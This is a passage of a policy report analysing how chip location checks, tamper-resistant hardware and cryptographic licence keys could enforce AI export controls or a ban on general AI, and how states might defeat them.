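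*Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026, is the most thorough comparison. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examine how the United States could detect chips smuggled to China, and sort the methods into five groups: physical inspections, inspections by mail (the owner sends chips in), video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, clues from nearby networks, and pings.

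They then judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare the two methods that passed, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on leads from pings.

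*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates surprise requests to return chips, a method CSET rejects, as highly effective, alongside pings and on-site inspections. It also gives an example of how an inspection can go wrong. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had shipped servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with fake serial-number stickers. Pings would have been harder to fool with replicas, which have no key and can't sign a challenge.

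Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that they detect violations but don't stop them. CSET writes that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but calls the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable".

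Feldgoise also considers it impossible to prevent smuggling completely, so the aim is to disrupt the large smuggling rings. That is reasonable for export controls, which work if they keep a rival short of chips, but much less reassuring for a ban on general AI. By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Only 1,000 H100s are enough for a run that Scher and colleagues would forbid. A tracking system could catch 99% of that many smuggled chips and still miss enough for several forbidden runs.

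### What the checks would cost

The landmark servers are cheap. IAPS estimates that software-only checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world, with more of them near restricted countries. Each would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 50 landmarks would cost between $2 million and $7 million over 20 years, even if the operator replaced all the servers every five years.

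CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its system needs servers, and someone also has to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Inspectors have to visit when a chip's response looks wrong.

Pings would be available sooner than most mechanisms that enforce a limit. Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contain security modules that could sign the replies after a firmware update, so regulators could track many chips already in use. Avellar and Grunewald include pings among the methods regulators could introduce within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a rough estimate of two to four years.

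### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology needed to track chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He wanted rules for checking where exported chips are and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was reportedly tracking its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

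On 15 May 2025, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which covered chip location, in the House of Representatives (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act* and replies that supporters don't want those things either.

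The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill in March 2026 and questioned whether the tracking was feasible. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. A ping would qualify, but so would on-site audits and, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements by the companies themselves.

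In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described amateur in law, identifies weaknesses in the committee's text. The text calls for "periodic" audits but does not say they must be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move chips back before the auditors arrive. It also asks for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the act becomes law. If officials read that literally, the standard would stay fixed at what was possible that year, which is a problem for a rule that has to last.

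Foster made the private assurances from Nvidia's staff public in November 2026. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm them, and Foster said the staff had never put them in writing. The account is plausible, since Nvidia had announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025. But the operator installs that kind of software, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator can also disable or remove it. The industry's objection to location reporting is therefore weak when a chip's owner cooperates, but stronger when the owner wants to cheat.

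The act's chances depend largely on whether negotiators include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The negotiators expected to release the bill's final text in December 2026. In the new year, Foster plans to introduce a further bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, checked before a chip could connect. That would revive the other half of Foster's 2025 plan and bring US law much closer to the operating licences that a ban would need.

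### Keeping location checks going for decades

The central calculation depends on the speed of light, which won't change, so it can't become obsolete as a cipher or a FLOP threshold can, but the rest of the system needs maintenance.

Network routes change as companies lay cables and redirect traffic, so the operator has to remeasure the delays and move landmarks periodically. Location records can also be wrong. In the cloud test, one of 169 measuring stations recorded an impossibly fast reply because its own operator had registered it in the wrong place. The landmarks also have to be kept secure from intruders. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km.

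Landmarks close to the chips give the best precision, but in a rival's territory they are also the easiest to seize. CSET proposes that the US government certify a trusted third party to run the landmark servers. That may work for American export controls, but China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust an operator certified by the other. If they led a regime together, they would have to keep agreeing on an operator for as long as the regime lasted.

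For a ban, the operator would probably need a landmark at every monitored facility as well as the few dozen regional ones. Country-level accuracy would not reveal that someone had moved 1,000 chips from a monitored building to a warehouse in the next town. A landmark on the site could detect the move if the chips reply at a predictable speed, because each kilometre of fibre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. Petrie and colleagues also expect very high precision from a nearby landmark.

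The system also needs a connection to the chips, and their owner can cut it. Some owners have good reasons to keep a data centre offline, and the Center for AI Safety suggests on-site audits for such sites. A state that wanted to break the ban could claim similar reasons for keeping a military computing centre offline. A chip that stops responding might be broken, in storage, switched off or on its way to a secret cluster, and inspectors would have to visit to find out which.

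In the design that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, a chip receives short-term permission to compute each time it passes a location check, and stops when the permission runs out. Owners then can't avoid the checks by disconnecting the chip, because it would stop working. This combines location verification with an operating licence, and it needs new tamper-resistant hardware. If chips had that hardware, the location check would matter less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* makes this point about strong versions of FlexHEG, since a chip that reliably enforced the rules would enforce them anywhere. Location checks are most useful before chips can do that, but owners can also evade the checks most easily during that period.

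Even a perfect location check doesn't show what the chip is doing. According to a Tech Policy Press article opposing the tracking bill, a processor in Singapore could be running regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is less of a problem for export controls, because they restrict where chips go. A ban on general AI would forbid the same training run in every country, even in a declared building whose chips answer every ping on time.

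Avellar and Grunewald treat how a chip is used as a separate question from where it is, and the methods they offer for checking use are weaker. They give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

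## Could a well-funded state defeat the tamper protection?

Most chip security protects a device's owner from other people. The secret key in a phone protects its user from thieves, and a trusted execution environment protects a cloud customer from hackers. Under a ban on general AI, the protection has to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and a reason to open it.

A state that owns the chips has laboratories and spare chips to practise on. A regime planned for 20 years gives the state's engineers 20 years to find a weakness in circuits that nobody can change after manufacture, and their tools would improve in the meantime. O'Gara and colleagues write that the instruments for imaging and altering circuits are already getting cheaper, and that newer methods of extracting secrets from chips use machine learning to get past established defences.

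People often call a device "tamper-proof" when they mean something weaker, so O'Gara and colleagues distinguish four terms. No relevant attacker has the resources to defeat a tamper-proof device, while some do have the resources to defeat a tamper-resistant one. If someone opens a tamper-evident device, an inspector will notice quickly and cheaply. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

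### Companies, armed groups and states

Ansari argues that nobody can judge a lock without saying who is attacking it, and sorts attackers by their means:

| Attacker | What the attacker can realistically do | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Exploit weak firmware or faulty licence checks; disguise training as other work | Signed firmware, secure boot and a root of trust (the secret key and fixed code on which a chip's other security checks rest) |
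| Well-resourced groups in countries with lax enforcement | Attack selected chips physically, with equipment anyone can buy | Hardened circuits, or a sealed enclosure around them |
| States with specialised laboratories | Alter individual chips, or plant a backdoor during design or manufacture | Inspection, dismantling of sample chips and registry checks, so that an attack leaves evidence |

The H100 already has most of the defences in the top row, but Ansari quotes a RAND finding that these defences do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. Ansari wants breaking a lock to cost companies and private groups more than obeying the rule. Against states, Ansari accepts that some locks may be broken and asks only that inspectors be able to discover it later.

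Besides money, attackers differ in how much they mind being caught, which is how CNAS sorts them. Some will barely risk an attack, some will spend heavily as long as the attack stays secret, and some attack openly. A state could switch groups suddenly. It has to hide its work while it wants the benefits of the treaty, but once it decides to leave, it no longer cares whether inspectors find broken seals.

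Petrie adds that a state may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in ciphers. A private project with $1 billion would have neither advantage.

### The cost of one break and of thousands

The cost of unlocking a stock of chips has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips:

cost = F + N × m

A well-funded state can afford to spend a great deal on finding a way to defeat the tamper protection. The enforcement regime is safe only if the cost of using that method on each chip stays high and the state needs a large number of chips.

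Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to alter or probe thousands of chips one by one. The strength of this argument depends on the compute limit, which determines how many chips a violator would have to unlock. By the run-time formula, 100 H100s would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months. If unlocking each chip cost $1 million, more than 30 times its price in 2025, the violator would pay $100 million, which most governments could afford. Reaching Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same five months would take 100,000 chips and $100 billion.

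A low limit makes physical locks less useful because a violator needs to break so few of them. But a dangerous system may take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 1,000 unlocked chips for five months, which would cost $1 billion on the same assumption.

All these figures are for attacks that have to be repeated on every chip. Some breaks don't have to be repeated, and m then falls close to zero.

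A shared secret, for example, can let an attack on one machine expose many others. In 2025, academics extracted a key from a single Intel server processor that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they could then sign false reports for programs running on other machines with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected computing by presenting a genuine certificate from a different computer. Every system that accepted such reports was exposed.

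Petrie's off-switches contain no private key, so this kind of break wouldn't unlock them. The sealed enclosures and location checks do depend on private keys, so their designers would have to give each chip its own key and make sure that an attacker can't use a key stolen from one chip to impersonate another.

A design flaw is another example. If every chip has the same mistake in the same circuit, the first person to find it has done most of the work of defeating the protection on all of them.

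Ansari worries most about a compromised factory. A state that controls a step in design, packaging or manufacture could plant a backdoor in a whole production run without having to open a finished chip.

Petrie proposes taking apart randomly chosen chips, photographing their circuits and comparing them with the approved design. If a share f of the chips is altered and inspectors dismantle n of them, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the factory changed every chip, one sample would be enough. If it changed only 1,000 in a million, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of picking an altered one, which would cost about $93 million at the H100's 2025 price. Major powers could afford this under a treaty, but inspectors would have to repeat it for every new design.

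It also assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that larger and more complicated chips are harder to attack but have more places to hide a malicious circuit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned chip to its design files among the unsolved research problems, and names untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for any mechanism built into the chip.

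### Many small locks or one sealed box

Petrie proposes thousands of security blocks to try to keep m high. An attacker who needs to disable most of 10,000 blocks has to succeed more than 5,000 times on each chip. If each block took an hour, one machine running continuously would need about seven months per chip, and 20 machines would need nearly three years to unlock 100 chips. An hour per block is a generous assumption for the attacker, because Petrie expects the circuits to be smaller than most editing tools can resolve and places security transistors next to essential ones so that a slip ruins the chip. Even so, three years is a short time for a state planning decades ahead.

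The protection depends on the blocks failing independently. Suppose an attack is free to attempt and fools any single block one time in ten. One attempt on the whole chip would fool about 1,000 of its 10,000 blocks, and the chance of fooling 5,000 would be practically zero. But the blocks are copies of one another, so an attack that exploits a mistake in their design works on all of them or on none, and the large number gives no protection. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography.

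A sealed enclosure lets designers concentrate stronger protection in one place, but a single successful break opens everything inside. Petrie and colleagues intend their version to withstand tampering by states.

Engineers have experience with such enclosures, but mostly on small devices. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research concerns smartcards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts. The sensors also need electricity, so an enclosure might not detect tampering while the chip is in a crate or during a power cut. Batteries would power them for a while. A more elegant solution is to derive the chip's key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key even when the power is off.

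An enclosure that destroys its contents when it detects tampering will sometimes do so by mistake. If one chip in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year, worth about $3 million. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would make tampering harder to detect. A state that wanted to cheat could also open chips itself and report them as false alarms.

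### How long other locks have lasted

Ansari found no evidence that anyone had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack. The best available evidence comes from other devices whose owners wanted to break them.

#### Server processors

Trusted execution environments in server processors are the existing technology most similar to the proposed mechanisms, and they have the worst record of resisting attack. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, protected computing arrived on Nvidia's H100 in 2023, and Chuang and colleagues broke it in October 2025, about two years later. They used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, though earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000.

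Chuang and colleagues say the attack affects nearly all server products of this type on the market. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6. The team also defeated AMD's latest generation, which had a new feature meant to stop earlier software attacks. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead report in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that researchers had already combined firmware flaws to extract the root secret from the first processors to use AMD's current scheme, and could then forge reports from them.

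The manufacturers had never promised that their chips would resist an attacker with physical access to the machine. Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot repair the processors now in use. Asad and colleagues explain the exclusion by noting that the cloud company usually runs both the building and the software. In its threat model, AMD does not trust that company as the operator of the software but does trust it not to attack the hardware.

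This was partly a commercial choice. Intel's older version for personal computers protected data in memory more strongly, but only up to 512 megabytes. For servers, Intel raised the limit to a terabyte and gave up the stronger protection. AI chips also need to move large amounts of data in and out of memory quickly, so their makers will face the same pressure. The record shows that features built for cloud customers will not hold against a hostile owner, but it is much weaker evidence about chips designed to resist one. Game consoles are better evidence for that case.

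#### Game consoles

A console maker wants its machine to run only approved software, and many owners want it to run other things. Like a chip's operating licence, the console's lock checks a signature before the machine will do anything. After hobbyists defeated the lock on the Xbox 360, Microsoft designed the 2013 Xbox One with that experience in mind. No one publicly broke the new lock until 2026, when one researcher, Markus Gaasedelen, demonstrated a break at a conference. TechSpot (2026) reports that the flaw is in code fixed permanently in the silicon, so Microsoft cannot repair it.

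TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the break complex, limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. In the cost formula, F was high and m is still considerable. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone may build a small add-on to automate the work, which would lower m.

Twelve years is remarkable for a mass-market product that people kept at home, and it is the strongest evidence that careful designers can do much better than the record of server processors suggests. But the attackers were mostly individuals with little money, and they had every reason to announce a success, whereas a state that unlocked its AI chips would keep quiet. The time to the first public break is therefore only an upper limit on how long the lock was secure.

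#### Television cards and payment modules

Pay-television companies had less success protecting the smartcards they issued from the 1990s to unlock paid channels. Pirates with modest resources broke several generations of cards, often within a few years of issue. The companies survived because the cards were cheap and separate from the television. They could mail everyone a new card or disable the pirated ones by broadcast, as the American company DirecTV did in January 2001. The lock in an AI chip is built in, so replacing it means replacing a chip that cost about $30,000.

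Banks keep the keys for cash machines and card payments in hardware security modules, sealed units that erase their keys when someone tries to open them. IBM's 4758, a widely used module, had the highest American government rating for physical protection. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge University used a software flaw to extract keys from one without breaching the casing. Banks have no reason to attack their own modules, so their experience is weak evidence of how well tamper protection would withstand a hostile owner with a laboratory.

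#### Nuclear weapon locks

The United States put locks called permissive action links on its nuclear weapons partly because it stationed the weapons in other countries. Bellovin, in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), says the locks are meant to stop enemies, terrorists and rogue troops, among others, and that allies were the original reason for them. One weapons designer said that bypassing the lock should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

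The locks on Soviet nuclear warheads came closer to a real test. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine inherited more than 1,600 warheads but not the codes to use them. Time's *Arms Control*, from the early 1990s, reported fears that Ukraine was 12 to 18 months from cracking the codes. Another report in Time said senior Russian officers estimated six months to a year. The officers had an interest in raising the alarm, so their shorter estimate deserves some suspicion. The Independent's *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting* doubted that the locks were as good as Russian officials implied, because the locks probably used older technology. Ukraine had also developed and built many of the missiles, as a chip-making state might have designed the chips it was trying to unlock.

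Nobody learned which estimate was right, because Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994 and gave up the arsenal, as Sinovets and Budjeryn recount. The locks only had to hold while governments negotiated. A delay of six to 18 months would also be valuable under a ban on general AI if other states used it to act, but those estimates don't suggest that a lock would hold for decades in a hostile state's hands.

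### AI as locksmith and burglar

AI makes flaws in software much easier to find. Attackers exploit only a small share of discovered flaws, but a state with a single target would be more thorough and could use AI tools to search one chip's firmware for years.

Chip firmware is software, so its makers too can use AI to find flaws, and they can send out fixes. Under the FlexHEG design, a chip that missed its regular update would stop working, so an owner couldn't keep an old version to exploit its flaws. Updates can't fix flaws in the circuits themselves, which is where the Xbox One's flaw was.

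Chipmakers' best opportunity to secure the circuits is before manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a component meets its specification under every condition in the model. They doubt that anyone could do this for a whole system, but think it worthwhile for the most critical parts. Petrie's signature-checking circuit is small enough to be a good candidate. Ansari describes automated tools that rediscovered flaws, previously found only by hand, in the protected areas of small processors. If AI makes this kind of checking cheap, designers could remove many of the mistakes that would otherwise make every chip vulnerable at once.

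A proof covers only the behaviour included in its model of the circuit, and a physical attack often works by making the circuit behave in ways the model leaves out. Someone who keeps the chip can also try again 15 years later, with better tools than its designers had when they checked it. A ban on general AI would slow the improvement of those tools somewhat, but it would leave existing AI models in use and allow narrow programs for analysing circuits.

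Replacing chips frequently would give attackers less time to break each design. O'Gara and colleagues observe that AI chips last around three years and that new generations appear about every two, so makers could fix known weaknesses in each generation and force attackers to start again. They also suggest varying the designs so that one break exposes only a fraction of all chips. Replacement would help only if owners gave up their old chips, because otherwise attackers could keep working on the generation they know best.

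### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Many supporters of chip-embedded mechanisms accept that a state will eventually be able to open its chips, but argue that the regime only needs to detect when this happens. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could give enough security wherever inspectors can visit occasionally, and Ansari compares the approach to nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors look for signs that a state has diverted material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats a tamper-proof chip as a tamper-evident one with an added penalty, since it destroys itself when someone opens it. The paper roughly estimates that such chips would take one to five years to develop.

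Arms control has long used seals to reveal tampering, and they have a poor record. A seal is meant to show that someone has been in, not to keep them out, so an attacker defeats it by leaving it looking untouched. In the 1990s, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States examined 79 seals without electronics, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the scientists defeated all 79 with quick, simple methods.

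A later, larger study, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), tested 198 more seals, including electronic ones, and demonstrated 289 successful attacks, with at least one for every seal. The expensive seals were not reliably better. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the team took four minutes on average to defeat a seal, and each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than one second. By the time of *ShmooCon talk 2010*, the group had studied 244 designs, 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

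Most of these seals were cheap commercial products, and none was a purpose-built enclosure that erases its own keys. Johnston and colleagues also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people used it, could greatly improve it, but users almost never made them.

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), Johnston and Warner, by then at Argonne National Laboratory, list 25 warning signs that a security measure is mostly for show. Two of them are great urgency to put the measure into use and the lack of close examination by anyone with a hacker's mentality. Chip locks for AI currently show both. Johnston and Warner advise bringing in hostile testers early and repeatedly, before the design is fixed. CNAS proposes something similar, a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips.

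Better seals would not change the fact that the inspected state controls the building where the chips are kept. Johnston and Warner discuss a device that measures a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors whether it is genuine without revealing the warhead's design. They think engineers can make the device reliable and keep it from leaking secrets, but they are much less sure that inspectors could ever trust its result if the inspected state had built, controlled and operated it. They say this problem may have no solution. A sealed AI chip in a military computing centre raises the same difficulty. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every government can check it, but each government would still have to be sure that the hardware in the other side's building matched the design.

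The computer industry responded to the 2025 attack by relying more on the physical security of data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in well-guarded data centres are more resistant because an attacker has to reach the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only processors that they know to be in secure locations. This is sensible for a customer who trusts the cloud company, but under a ban the guards would work for the state that the inspectors suspect.

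Inspectors therefore need to be on site often, or to have their own equipment there. A violator with 1,000 unlocked H100s would need about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and one with 10,000 would need about a day and a half. Inspectors who came every three months might find conclusive evidence of a run that had finished weeks earlier. To catch a run in time, they would have to visit at intervals shorter than the time the state needed to unlock the chips and complete the run. Locks that are hard to break help even if they eventually fail, because each extra week of work on the chips gives inspectors another week to notice. A state that no longer minded being caught could expel the inspectors on the first day, and from then on the evidence would be useful only to those who already intended to act.

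Baker and colleagues expect that mechanisms in the chip and monitoring devices attached to it can probably be circumvented until research has advanced substantially. They would use them alongside whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, none of which depends on the chip being secure. They cannot say how well these other methods would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A state might need only a few people to plant a backdoor at a factory, but it would need many more, working over months or years, to unlock chips one at a time, and any of them could reveal the violation.

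## Can the keys and the authority behind them last?

A chip's lock can become less reliable over time even if nobody attacks it. Its signatures can become easier to forge, and the governments that control its keys can quarrel or cease to exist.

### Fixed keys and replaceable keys

A chip checks each licence against a public key, and designers have to decide whether anyone can change that key after the chip leaves the factory. Petrie would build the key into the circuit itself, in a form called mask ROM, where no owner or hacker can replace it. The maker could instead write the key into the finished chip with one-time fuses, but then someone could write the wrong key, by mistake or on purpose.

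The authority can't replace a chip's public key, so a thief who copied the private key could issue unlimited licences to every chip with the matching public key. The authority could stop this only by getting the chips back. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips to limit the damage. The batches would have to be small, since even 1,000 unlocked H100s are enough for a forbidden run. If the authority instead lost every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives thieves another target.

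A replaceable key would let the authority recover from a theft, but anyone allowed to replace the key could install their own. Engineers often compromise by fixing a master public key in the chip and keeping the matching private key in a vault, where it is used only to sign replacements for an everyday key. The authority can then change the everyday key every year, but not the master key.

The list of rightful key holders also changes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that assemblers load the public keys of major states into each sealed-enclosure device. A device assembled this way in 1985 would have held a key for the Soviet Union, which broke up into 15 states six years later.

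### What a quantum computer would do to the signatures

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm, which is widely used and well tested. Its private key is a secret number d, and its public key is

Q = d × G

Here G is a publicly known point on a curve, and the multiplication means adding d copies of G together under the curve's rules of addition. A computer can calculate Q from d almost instantly. For a 256-bit key, recovering d from Q would take an ordinary computer around 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than it could perform.

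In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer quickly recover the private key d from the public key. The public key is not a secret, so the attacker wouldn't have to open a chip. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), one run of the algorithm is enough. The attacker could then unlock every chip that relied on the key. Longer keys would help little. A Google team calculates in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the machine needs roughly 4.5 error-corrected quantum bits (qubits) per bit of key, so a key twice as long needs a machine only about twice as large.

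Nobody has built such a computer, but estimates of the size it needs have fallen fast. The Google team's design uses about 1,200 error-corrected qubits. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* estimates that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits running for a few minutes, about 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Google's Willow processor has 105, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, but the Google researchers warn against expecting gradual progress. They withheld their circuits and published only a proof that the circuits have the stated properties. That kept such a design from the public for about three months. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) mentions an openly published design from June that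 needs similar resources.

These estimates mostly concern cryptocurrency theft, where a thief may have only minutes to act. A state that wanted a licence key could wait much longer and use a smaller machine. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 20,000 qubits of a different type would be enough. A 26-day wait would matter little for a key that stays in millions of chips for 20 years.

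Governments have started to set deadlines for replacing these signatures. A June 2026 US executive order requires the most sensitive federal systems to use post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers, by 31 December 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, set the wider timetable in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will discourage the vulnerable schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*). This covers every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

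These rules do not bind AI chips. But CNAS estimates that licensed chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If those chips relied on ECDSA alone, they would reach full coverage after the US government had stopped trusting ECDSA in its most sensitive systems.

The transition may also run late. NIST thinks that adopting the new algorithms across deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, and the research organisation MITRE found that signatures are lagging behind encryption (Ivezic 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). Most organisations can reasonably replace encryption first, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts it. But a chip with a fixed key would keep accepting forged signatures for as long as the chip works.

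Replaceable keys would help only if the authority changed them before anyone had a suitable quantum computer. After that, an attacker could also forge the signature on a replacement key. Chips that had gone missing before the change would still trust the old key, and their owners could unlock them once such a computer existed.

### The RSA records of September 2026

Safety margins can shrink without a quantum computer. RSA, another common signature scheme, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number, and *New RSA number factored* rates factoring it as about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (Weis 2026).

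Lu and Weis used AI agents to adapt existing software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the factoring records to faster engineering, not new mathematics, and estimates that the 2,048-bit keys now in common use are still about 35 billion times harder to break.

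The records don't apply directly to ECDSA, but they show how quickly a security margin can shrink when skilled engineering becomes cheap. Weis thinks many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips could break 1,024-bit keys, which were standard in the early 2000s. If an engineer had built one permanently into a chip's circuits in 2004, it would have stayed secure for 22 years at most, about the length of the ban that ControlAI proposes.

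### Fitting larger signatures into small locks

Post-quantum signatures exist, but they are much larger. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) gives the sizes of the main replacements:

| Scheme | Signature size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with a 256-bit key | 64 bytes | Elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break |
| Falcon-512 | 656 bytes | Lattices, a newer kind of mathematical problem |
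| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | Lattices |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 17,088 bytes | Hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints that nobody can feasibly reverse |

Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per security block. Ordinary on-chip memory takes six transistors per bit, so storing one ML-DSA-44 signature would take about 116,000, nearly three times the allowance for the whole block. With that memory added, ten thousand blocks would occupy about 2% of an H100, up from 0.5%, assuming the circuit for checking the signature grew no larger. That seems acceptable, and a block that processed the signature in pieces would need less memory.

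SLH-DSA would also require a lot of computing by the authority. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025) reports that producing one of the smallest SLH-DSA signatures takes about 131 milliseconds. With a million chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, the authority would need about 30,000 processors signing around the clock.

The sealed enclosure adapts more easily, because each device has one guarantee processor that checks far fewer signatures. The older hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS have moderately sized signatures and might suit it. However, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) warns that the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. This makes backups dangerous, because an authority that restored its system from last month's copy could also restore last month's count of used keys, and sign again with keys it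 had used since then.

Lattice schemes are newer than elliptic-curve schemes, and cryptographers are still testing them. In late 2026, a panel of 21 cryptographers published an initial assessment of Anthropic's findings about lattice cryptography. A designer who fixed only ML-DSA in the silicon would again be relying on one scheme, which is why Petrie wants several kinds of lock on each chip.

One of Petrie's kinds of licence uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, the authority keeps a copy, and a licence is valid only if it contains the 50 bits the block requests. After about 100 licences, roughly five years' worth, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would have to guess the other 25 bits of the next licence. That would take about 33 million guesses, or a year if the block makes the attacker wait a second for each. After ten years at the same rate,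 ordinary use could have exposed all the bits to the eavesdropper. To make the secret last even that long, Petrie would issue these licences only monthly, which gives a violator time to finish a forbidden run.

### Who signs

A national regulator or a chip company could hold the signing key, but a rival state would not trust either for long. Petrie therefore suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to produce a signature.

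Suppose five states each hold a key and a chip accepts any licence with three signatures. Three states acting together can then authorise a training run that the ban forbids, even if the other two object. Three states that refuse to sign can stop every chip in the world. Changing the number of signatures makes one of these dangers smaller and the other larger:

| Signatures needed, out of five | States needed to authorise a forbidden run | States needed to stop every chip |
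|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

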